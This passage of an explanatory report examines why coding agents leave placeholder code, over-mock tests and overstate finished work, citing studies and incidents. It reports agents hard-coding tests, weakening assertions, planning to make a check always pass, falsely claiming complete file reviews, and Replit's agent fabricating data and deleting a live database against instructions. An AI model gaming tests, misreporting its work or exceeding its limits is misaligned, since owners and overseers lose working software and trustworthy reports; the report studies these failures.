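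The zeros for the runs without the suite also need care. Those agents didn't supply a demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each run and connected it to the library. This made dead parts impossible in these runs, though parts could still be absent. One of the Claude libraries had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, and the researchers' demo handled that instead, but the study counts no absent part there. The demos also affected the scores. One supplied navigation that the library lacked, and the GPT-5.5 score fell from 170 to 148 when the researchers removed it.

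The study shows that these agents can pass nearly every test without building the library, even when instructed to build one. With one task, one version of one harness and three runs per condition, it can't show how often agents do this in general, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. If Claude neglected the library in half of all runs with the warning, three good runs in a row would still happen one time in eight. The behaviour was also uneven. Four of Claude's six runs with the suite passed all 222 tests with a library that the demo used, and keyboard navigation stayed in the library in almost every run. The task may also make the problem more likely, since a library needs a separate program to display it, whereas the tests for `refund` would call the function directly.

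### Whether the agent did as it was told

People can defend these agents by saying they were told to make the tests pass and did. If that was the whole request, the special-cased `refund` satisfies it. A test can also record a real requirement that looks arbitrary. The owner may have frozen order 1002 because of suspected fraud, and the function should then reject every refund on it.

The results partly support this argument. Claude Sonnet 4 gamed 51% of impossible tasks when the request was simple and 7% when the user asked for a general solution and forbade hard-coding. Users can therefore prevent much of its hard-coding by saying what they want in the request.

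But in the cases above, the user asked for more than passing tests. Anthropic's integral example asked for a working function, with tests to check it, and a function that returns one third for x² over any range doesn't compute the integral. In the Angular study, the instructions for all 18 runs asked for a reusable library, and even the version without the warning told the agent to cover what the task required as well as pass the tests. Some models also kept hard-coding after the user had told them not to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 80% of impossible tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview still gamed 20% of them in 2026.

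The argument is also weaker when the agent can report the problem. An agent that can't satisfy a test can deliver the general solution and say which test fails, instead of adding a special case or giving up. If it does add a special case, it can say so, as Claude Opus 4 did when it noted that the expected value looked wrong. The owner can then correct the test or accept the workaround.

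## Mocked dependencies in tests and in shipped code

Tests that use mocks can pass because the code they should check never runs, unlike tests of a special-cased function, which pass because they cover too few inputs. A mock written for testing can also end up in the program that customers use.

### What a mock is for

A mock of the payment provider keeps the shop's tests from moving real money. It also lets them run quickly, give the same result every time and work when the provider is offline. *Executable but Unfaithful* cites an earlier finding that developers introduce 83% of tests with mocks when the real dependency is hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

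Testers distinguish five kinds of stand-in, which they call test doubles.

| Test double | What it does | Example for `refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a gap and does nothing | A logger that the test ignores |
| Stub, in the testers' sense | Gives canned responses | A provider that always returns receipt r-1 |
| Spy | Records calls for the test to check | A provider that keeps a list of requested refunds |
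| Mock, in the narrow sense | Checks that the code makes the expected calls | A provider that expects one refund of $40 |
| Fake | Works, in a simplified way | A provider that keeps charges in memory and rejects refunds above them |

Many programmers use the word "mock" for all five. The following test replaces the provider with one and runs against a small test database, in which order 1001 has a balance of $40 and the charge number ch-1001.

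```python
def test_refund_pays_once():
    with patch("shop.payments") as provider:
        provider.refund.return_value = Receipt(id="r-1")
        result = refund(1001, 40)
    assert result["refund_id"] == "r-1"
    provider.refund.assert_called_once_with("ch-1001", 40)
```

The `patch` line swaps the provider for a mock, and the next line sets the mock's canned response. The last line, a mock assertion, checks that `refund` called the provider exactly once with the right charge and amount. This is a proper use of a mock because the test replaces only the outside provider and runs everything else. An empty `refund`, or one that always returns "ok", would fail the test.

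The test still doesn't show that refunds work. If the provider counts in cents, `refund` would request 40 cents instead of $40, and the test would pass because the mock accepts any number. To catch this, the shop needs a test that reaches the real provider, for example through a practice account.

### Tests that replace the missing code

Now suppose the agent moves the balance check into a separate function, `check_balance`, which `refund` calls before it pays. The agent leaves `check_balance` as a stub containing only `pass`, and writes this test:

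```python
def test_refund_above_balance():
    with patch("shop.check_balance", side_effect=RefundError):
        with pytest.raises(RefundError):
            refund(1002, 60)
```

The test replaces `check_balance` with a mock that always raises the error, then confirms that the error appears. It passes, although the real program would now pay out $60 on an order with a balance of $25. Someone who reads only the test's name and result would conclude that the rule works.

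The same mock could be useful for testing what `refund` does after a rejection, such as whether it avoids calling the provider. Another test would have to run the real `check_balance`. Whether a mock hides missing work depends on what it replaces and on what the other tests cover.

### How often agents add mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* covers 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 active GitHub projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Each project had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor.

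A configuration file doesn't prove that an agent wrote anything, so the researchers also searched the author and co-author fields of each commit for the names of these and other agents. They found 48,563 agent commits, and all 500 they checked by hand were correctly identified. The hand check couldn't show how many agent-written commits carry no agent's name, and any such commits are in the comparison group.

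A program looked for mocks by searching test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "spy" or "fake". It was right in 94 of 100 commits checked by hand.

| Measure | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Share of those test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| Share of all commits that add mocks to tests | 8.1% | 3.4% |

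The last row, calculated from the study's counts, combines the first two. Agents add mocks to tests more than twice as often per commit, partly because they work on tests more often.

Some of the ten-point difference in the second row may come from the kinds of project that use agents. The researchers therefore compared agents with other authors in the same projects. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers call negligible. In projects created in 2025, the share calculated from the study's counts was 34% for agents and 29% for others.

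These rates don't measure whether a mock was appropriate. The detector would count the test that replaces the payment provider and the test that replaces `check_balance` the same way. The researchers say the higher rate may reflect overuse, and they leave the question of which mocks were avoidable to future work. They looked only at test files, so the study doesn't cover mocks in shipped code.

A high rate of mocking can also reflect instructions. Home Assistant, a home automation project, instructs agents in a configuration file to mock external services, and its agents made 61 commits that added mocks. The file for browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Five agent commits there contained mocks, and two of them seemed to break the rule. Most projects give no such guidance. Of the roughly 112,000 CLAUDE.md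 files (instructions for Claude Code) on GitHub in October 2025, about 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks.

The study also found that agents use a narrower range of test doubles. Agents had added something named a "fake" in 32% of the projects, and other authors had in 57%. A fake provider that rejects excessive refunds can expose a missing balance check, but a canned approval can't. The percentages count projects with at least one example, though, and other authors had often made far more commits with mocks, which gave them more chances to use each kind. In the typical project with few agent commits, other authors had made 12 such commits and agents had made one.

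### Mocks that run but don't match

Even an appropriate mock can behave wrongly. *Executable but Unfaithful* tests whether models and agents can write good mocks for 165 functions from real Java and Python projects. For each function, the researchers removed the mocks, their canned responses and the mock assertions from a complete set of tests, and the agent had to write them back in. The agent could read the function and run the tests, but the researchers had deleted the code of the real dependencies to simulate a lack of access to them.

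The three agents were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, all running the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, with a limit of five minutes per task. The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing each mock with the original, detail by detail. For a mock assertion, the details are which object receives the call, which method, with what arguments and how many times. The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's items that match the original, and recall R, the share of the original items that the agent reproduced:

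F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the original tests had four mock assertions and the agent wrote three, two of which matched, P would be 2/3, R would be 1/2 and F1 would be 57%. The table shows averages for the three agents.

| Measure | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases that passed | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| F1 for the choice of what to mock | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| F1 for canned responses | 49.5% | 68.8% |
| F1 for mock assertions | 44.6% | 62.4% |

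The agents usually mocked the right dependencies, but often got the mocks' responses or the test's checks wrong. Return values were the hardest part of the responses. For `refund`, an agent can see in the code that the provider returns something with an `id`, but not whether the provider raises an error or returns a receipt marked "declined" when the shop has already refunded the charge. An error message from a failed test rarely reveals this.

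Running the tests helped agents pass them, but did not make the mocks more faithful. On Java, DeepSeek passed 44.1% of test cases when it wrote the mocks in a single attempt, and between 71% and 89% inside an agent. On Python, the pass rate was about 86% either way, but the F1 score for returned values was 64.5% for the model alone and 49.5% for the agents. When the time limit rose from five minutes to ten, the agents passed more tests, but their F1 scores for canned responses and mock assertions fell slightly on Python and more on Java.

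An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. In a task from Zipkin, a system for tracing requests through software, the original test required exactly two calls to a method that looks up a database version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which made the test pass but left it unable to detect a third call. With a similar change, `test_refund_pays_once` would pass even if `refund` paid a customer twice.

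To measure this effect, the researchers used mutation testing, planting faults such as a repeated call, a changed argument or a missing call. They kept only faults that the original mock assertions caught and the other assertions missed. The agents' tests caught 60–71% of these faults on Java and 70–90% on Python, depending on the agent. DeepSeek alone caught 69% on Java and 97.5% on Python. One of the agents' most common errors was leaving out mock assertions altogether.

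The score is limited because it measures agreement with human-written mocks rather than with the real dependency. An agent's canned response can differ from the original and still be realistic, and the original can be wrong about the real service. A stricter test can also fail when nothing is broken, as Zipkin's original test would if its developers later stored the database version to avoid a second lookup. The results on planted faults are stronger evidence because the tests missed real changes in behaviour, though some of those changes may be harmless too.

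The low scores may also overstate the problem in everyday work. Agents can often read a dependency's source code or call the real service, but in the study they could do neither. The closest everyday equivalent is a paid or private service for which the agent has no password or documentation. The study also used only one model for its agents, so a stronger model might score higher.

### Mocks in the program that users run

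An agent that has no access to the payment provider needs something in its place to start the shop's program at all. It might write this:

```python
key = os.environ.get("PAYMENTS_KEY")
payments = PaymentClient(key) if key else MockPayments()
```

The program uses the real client if the server has a key for the provider, and otherwise uses the mock class from the first example. This is convenient on the agent's machine, but if someone misspells the key's name on the live server, the shop will confirm refunds to customers without paying them. Without the fallback, the program would stop with an error, and the owner would find the mistake quickly.

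`test_refund_pays_once` can't catch this because it replaces `payments` before calling `refund`. It would pass whether `payments` was the real client or `MockPayments`, and even if the agent had never written a client and had set `payments = None`.

Sample data can stay in a program in the same way. A page that lists recent refunds might contain this function:

```python
def list_refunds():
    return db.recent_refunds() or SAMPLE_REFUNDS
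```

In Python, an empty list counts as false, so on a day without refunds the page shows invented refunds. The sample data makes the page look finished during a demonstration, and the owner can't tell from the page that the listed customers don't exist.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr.AI, reported a similar problem in July 2025, during 12 days of building software with the AI agent from Replit, a browser-based programming service. Hindustan Times' *CEO apologises after Replit AI goes rogue, deletes firm’s data* quotes his complaint that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He also said that it had misreported a unit test result, and that none of the 4,000 people in one database existed. On the ninth day, according to Lemkin, the agent deleted the live production database, although he had told it to make no changes.

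Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". His statement, as Hindustan Times quotes it, doesn't mention the invented records, so that part rests on Lemkin's account. The newspaper also doesn't explain how the 4,000 invented people got into the database or whether the program presented them as real customers. Invented people are normal in a test database but become a problem if the owner takes them for customers, as Lemkin's complaint suggests he did.

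Masad said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. This should make it harder for an agent to delete live data while building a program, and it gives sample records a separate database. It wouldn't remove a fallback like the one in `list_refunds`, because that function's invented records are in the code.

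## What in training data and rewards encourages placeholders

An empty function or a leftover mock looks the same whatever led the model to write it. Each stage of training could teach the habit in a different way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model or a set of tests) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

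### Placeholders in public code

Public code contains many deliberate gaps. Programmers leave TODO comments, courses hand out exercise files with "your code here" in each function body, and tutorials put "..." in place of lines they have already shown. A model that has learned to predict such text will write a placeholder wherever one is a likely continuation. A request that reads like the start of a tutorial may therefore get a tutorial-style answer that omits the tedious parts.

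Even a small chance of writing a placeholder adds up over a long job. If a model gives 2% of its functions a placeholder body, a program with 50 functions has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one.

This explanation is an inference from how pretraining works and what public code contains. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same code, but with the placeholders removed from one copy's training set, and count the stubs each copy writes. Other findings are only indirect evidence. The small C++ models left more than a quarter of their functions as stubs, which could be because they were continuing text in the usual way or because they couldn't write the functions. Later training can also override pretraining, as when the length of GLM-4-9B's output followed its fine-tuning examples and not the longer texts it had seen before.

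### Early stopping learned from short runs

Developers often train a small agent by recording every command and result as a stronger model solves tasks in a terminal, then fine-tuning the small model to take the same actions. These records can be very long, so developers may keep only the beginning of each one to save time. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on the same set of completed runs, cutting every run at one of four lengths each time. Each trained model then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

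| Tokens kept from each run | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 78 | 61 |
| about 8,000 | 22 hours | 25 | 97 | 72 |
| about 12,000 | 35 hours | 29 | 111 | 82 |
| about 16,000 | 51 hours | 26 | 110 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short cut-offs make agents stop too early. One likely reason is that a 4,000-token cut-off removes the ending of every longer run, so the model only sees jobs being finished in short runs. It also sees less of the later work, such as repairing a failed command or checking a result.

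Longer examples helped only up to a point. Successful runs averaged 10.8 steps with the 12,000-token cut-off and 12.7 with the 16,000-token one, which the researchers describe as over-persistence. Training on short beginnings first and then adding only the later parts that the model already found most likely raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126.

A limit on steps during RL may have a similar effect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that agents trained on short interactions can stop prematurely even when they have room to continue. One of the cited studies, *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025), also tested whether a prompt can reverse an early stop. An agent running on a 12-billion-parameter model had up to 30 steps for each of 62 web tasks, although most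 such tasks need about six. Whenever it declared a task complete, the researchers told it to pause and think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%, or roughly three more tasks. In one case the agent had found the address that the user wanted, then realised on the second look that the task was to change the address on file. Repeated prompts sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

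These experiments are good evidence that short training runs can teach small models to stop early. They don't count placeholders, so they can't show whether an agent that is about to stop fills the remaining functions with stubs or leaves them out.

### When the grader can't check the work

In preference training, people or models compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. In model-graded RL, a model scores each attempt. In both cases the grader may see only the final message and some of the files, a limitation researchers call partial observability. For example, the grader can read that a refund feature works but may have no way to check whether money reached a customer.

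A simple calculation shows why this could favour stubs. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point if the grader approves it and 0 if not. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt at the whole job wins approval, and d the chance that the grader catches a stub that the agent presents as complete. Full work has a cost c and the stub a smaller cost s. The average payoffs are

full work: q − c

stub presented as complete: (1 − d) − s

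The stub therefore pays more whenever d < 1 − q + c − s.

A model doesn't get tired, so the costs exist only if the training set-up creates them, for example with a penalty for long answers or a token limit that cuts off long attempts. The table uses invented values of 0.3 for c and 0.05 for s, and assumes the grader gives 0.3 points to an agent that delivers a stub and discloses the gap.

| What the agent delivers | Grader catches no stubs | Catches 20% | Catches 35% | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
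|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work on an easy job (q = 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full work on a hard job (q = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stub presented as complete | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Stub with the gap disclosed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A stub and the full work earn the same average reward when the grader catches 35% of stubs on the easy job and 75% on the hard one. If it catches 90%, the best choice on the hard job is to deliver the stub and admit the gap, but only because this grader gives partial credit for that. Without partial credit, admitting the gap would never increase the reward. Even with both effort penalties set to zero, the stub still earns more if the grader approves stubs more often than honest attempts.

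If a model sometimes writes a stub by chance and the stub scores well, training makes stubs more likely, even if the model never calculates that they score well.

Smyth and colleagues make the same argument in words. As tasks get harder or more tedious, completing them takes more effort, while claiming to have completed them still takes little. They point out that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. Halstead and Westover apply similar reasoning to deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a reward model scores an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. They argue that a model willing to lie about its reasoning will earn more reward under this method than one that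 never lies about it.

Besides a flawed grader, Smyth and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If every training task is easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, the reward never separates finishing from claiming to finish, and the difference appears only when a user assigns a longer job. Longer and harder training tasks might help in this case, but a better grader wouldn't. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, so the payoff argument shows what a weak grader would encourage but not how much of the behaviour comes from weak grading.

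### When tests give the reward

When tests determine the reward, any program that passes them earns full reward. The special-cased `refund` that rejects every request on order 1002 would score as well as the working version. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a frontier model that, during training, planned in its written reasoning to get around the tests by making a function called `verify` always return true.

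RL also often gives a whole attempt a single score. If an agent writes nine good functions and one stub that no test reaches, the score reinforces the stub along with the good functions.

There is experimental evidence that this kind of training increases specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models, with and without RL for reasoning, and reported that the training increased gaming by 32% to 170%. These are relative figures, so a model that gamed 10% of tasks before the training would game between 13% and 27% after it. The study covers gaming in general and doesn't isolate placeholders, but it includes a comparison that the payoff argument lacks.

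### OpenAI's explanation for o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, sometimes claimed to have taken actions that it hadn't. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes this to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

OpenAI can inspect its own graders and training records, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess. But its change did not solve the wider problem. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files, then checked which files the agents had opened. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where they had skipped at least one file. The reviews were long but feasible, and the collections fit within the models' context windows. Training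 a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a feasible one.

More direct evidence comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers used versions of the model saved at different points in an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.

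Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete its coding task without that tool.

| Version of the model | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

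The late version acted much more on its beliefs about the grader. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers gave the copies opposite beliefs about harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks the grader prefers. Here too the models followed the preferences they believed the grader had more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

The difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than it had before fine-tuning, probably by making it pay more attention to honesty in general. These versions had no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that RL can make a model put a grader's approval ahead of its developer's wishes. Applying it to stubs requires a further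 inference, because breaking a promise to finish a task isn't the same as pretending to have finished it.

A model can also learn to cheat without reasoning about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker that makes the test program skip difficult tests. An agent that fills hard functions with `pass` could be following a similar habit.

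### Apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls a broader version of this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes it as a tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals. His account rests mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, he found that Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left out parts of the work and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check.

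In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on something else while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It also left out the interruptions he had asked for and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

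Greenblatt suspects that RL on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. He also suggests that training may have rewarded finishing early, either through a length penalty or because attempts that outgrew the context window failed. He noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context ran out. In the payoff calculation, visible failure lowers the approval rate q for full work, and a length penalty raises its cost c.

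Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "Potemkin work" for what could follow if models try to do well only where success is easy to verify. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and doesn't think current models are pursuing a deliberate plan.

His account describes what an experienced user saw and gives few counts. He says he often gives models very difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, so the problems are probably rarer in ordinary programming. Both models also predate Claude Opus 5. The account is useful as a detailed description of the behaviour, but it can't establish that RL caused it.

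### Lack of ability or a misread request

Models leave some work unfinished simply because they can't do it. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested models on workflows of three lengths, labelled 4, 8 and 16. A model trained on the shortest workflows completed 5 of 20 tasks at length 8 and none of 20 at length 16. When models were trained and tested at the same length, even the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 17 of 20 at length 16. The failures therefore seem to come from a lack of practice at longer workflows, and can be explained without a grader that rewards appearances.

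An agent can also lose information it needs. *T1* (2026), a study of RL for terminal agents, describes training runs in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise the agent's full history failed because the requested summary didn't fit the space available. The agent kept only a short fragment of its history and repeated work it had already done. Its average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more task attempts ran out of time. *T1* warns that penalising long attempts would leave the memory problem unsolved. By the payoff calculation, the penalty would also make stubs more attractive, because it would lower the net reward for full work.

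An agent that misreads a request can leave similar gaps. The owner may want `refund` to pay customers, but if the agent thinks the job is a screen design that needs only sample responses, it would deliver a mock in good faith.

Several tests can help to separate these explanations, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Test | If the model lacks the ability | If it misread the request | If training rewarded looking finished |
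|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing part alone, in a new session | It usually fails again | It usually succeeds | It usually succeeds |
| Ask whether it followed all the instructions | It may or may not notice the gap | It says yes until someone clarifies the request | It can name the gap |
| Change its belief about what the grader rewards | Little change | Little change | The number of hidden gaps changes |

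Greenblatt tried the question in the second row, asking Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, and it typically said at once that it hadn't. This is evidence against the model having misread the request, because it could correctly compare its work with the instructions. But the question may be leading. Greenblatt also reports that when he asked a model to review something for issues, it took this as a hint that there was one and repeatedly asked him where it was. A fair test would also ask agents that had finished the job, and count how often they wrongly said they hadn't.

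Smyth and colleagues found a result similar to the one in the first row. When they told six models to hand substantial parts of the file reviews to subagents, which are further agents that the main one starts, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%. The models could evidently open most of the files they had skipped when working alone. But subagents also bring fresh context windows, so the instruction may have made the task easier as well as changing how the agents approached it.

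*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that letting a model abandon a task it couldn't accomplish reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. Some of the gaming therefore seems to come from models that are stuck and have no approved way to say so, but the rest seems to have other causes.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a training method that could help show whether a model detected a gap in its work. After answering, the model writes a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A second reward model scores only this report, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model can therefore earn full reward for reporting that `refund` is a stub, even if the main grader accepted the stub. If the report names a gap that the answer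 doesn't, the model had enough information to disclose it. If the report also misses the gap, the model may have misread the request, failed to detect the problem or learned to hide it in both places.

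## How agents describe unfinished work in their final reports

The shop owner relies largely on the agent's messages, especially the closing one, to find out that `refund` still uses a mocked payment provider.

### Four reports on the same gap

Suppose the agent has written the balance check and the step that records the refund, but the shop's program still creates `MockPayments`. The agent's report could take any of four forms.

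| Kind of report | What the agent writes | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claim | "Refunds now work end to end." | That customers will get their money, which is false |
| Omission | "I added the balance check and now record each refund." | Nothing about the provider |
| Disclosure in a code comment | The same message, with "TODO: use real provider" above the mock in the file | About the mock, if they open that file and read that line |
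| Open admission | "The provider is still a mock. Customers won't receive money yet." | What is missing and what it means |

Every sentence in the message is true, but the message misleads because the owner asked for a function that pays customers, and a list of finished steps with no exceptions suggests that the whole job is done. Adding "All done" would turn the omission into a false claim. The comment shows that the agent had the information but left it out of the message.

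Researchers make these distinctions differently, which affects their figures. Yang and colleagues look for false or unsupported claims, so they don't count reports that merely fail to mention the missing part. Smyth and colleagues count omissions as well. None of the studies in this section counts disclosures in code comments separately, so their figures don't show how often a comment is the only warning.

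### What agents overstate

Yang and colleagues studied what inaccurate reports look like, starting with 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Two of the researchers compared each claim with the session's record of commands, outputs and file changes, and could establish what was wrong with 339 claims.

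| Problem with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success: a required part is missing or a problem remains | 110 | 32.4% |
| Overstated success: the code fails under a condition that the claim covers | 71 | 20.9% |
| Overstated success: a partial result serves as proof that the feature works | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported number, action or check result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Wrong technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
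| Work or results credited to the wrong file, feature or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Overstated success accounts for 235 claims, or 69.3%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have two labels. A report that all methods are finished, when one contains only `pass`, would belong in the first row. Yang and colleagues don't count stubs separately, and the row also includes other gaps, such as a form the agent forgot to update.

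In one case from the third row, a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode hung at startup. The agent working on it rebuilt the plugin and tested its initialisation separately with a mock client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and wouldn't hang. The user tried it at once, and it hung again. The test result was accurate, but the test hadn't used OpenCode's actual services. The researchers suggest that a faithful report would give the test result and add, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

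Another case comes closer to a stub. A user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them, then said that this "ensures tables exist". The errors came back after a restart. The new code called a routine that split the database commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine had no more effect than an empty function, though it contained plenty of logic.

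These percentages cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. Users can easily notice a feature that fails on first use but may not challenge a wrong explanation of a bug, so overstated success probably makes up a larger share of these errors than of all false claims.

### How common inaccurate reports are

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 162 of 435 ordinary reports (37.24%). They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher checked the claims against the records and another verified the result. Of the 162 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

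Not all of these claims hide unfinished work, since a wrong file count also qualifies, and the researchers don't break the sample down by category. They also say the figure describes their sample and doesn't estimate the rate across the whole collection of sessions. That collection contains only logs that developers chose to publish from public projects. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may have left no log, which could exclude some of the worst reports. The count also leaves out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records.

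Tang and colleagues found 16,118 developer complaints, of which 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions. Only ignored instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this wasn't true. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when the required file was missing.

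The share of inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even though problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message. The share could have risen without any increase in false reports, because faulty code and some other problems declined. More of the later sessions also came from command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in agents inside code editors. Within each group the share still rose, but neither rise was statistically significant.

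In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.29 further messages to get an inaccurate report corrected, with a median of three. One case in ten took about nine or more. The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. These figures also cover finishing the missing work, so they overstate the effect of the false claim alone. A language model labelled 40.28% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software.

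### Reviews that agents could have finished

In real sessions, it is often unclear whether the agent could have done the missing work. The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues assigned avoid much of that doubt, because the agents had enough room to read every file. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, in which the agent has to:

- turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief;
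- check a collection of mathematical proofs;
- audit the security of a billing service;
- review the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure;
- decide whether a payments service is ready for release.

The prompts contain no pressure to finish, and they include a request to explain how the agent scoped the review, which is an obvious place to mention skipped files.

The researchers ran eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line agents and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. There were 1,140 runs in total.

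The rule for counting a file as read is lenient. A program counts the whole file if the agent's tools returned even one line that appears in none of the other files. An agent that searches for "refund" and sees one such line of a 500-line file gets credit for reading the whole file. Anything a subagent reads counts too.

Even so, agents missed at least one file completely in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final message and any saved report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. By its count, the agent explicitly claimed a full review in 409 runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The table shows six of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

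| Model | Every file read | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

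Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 8 runs, but in 54 others it did not mention that its review was incomplete. A test that counted only false statements would therefore rank it as the most honest of the twelve models. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap in its review, it always either admitted the gap or claimed there was none.

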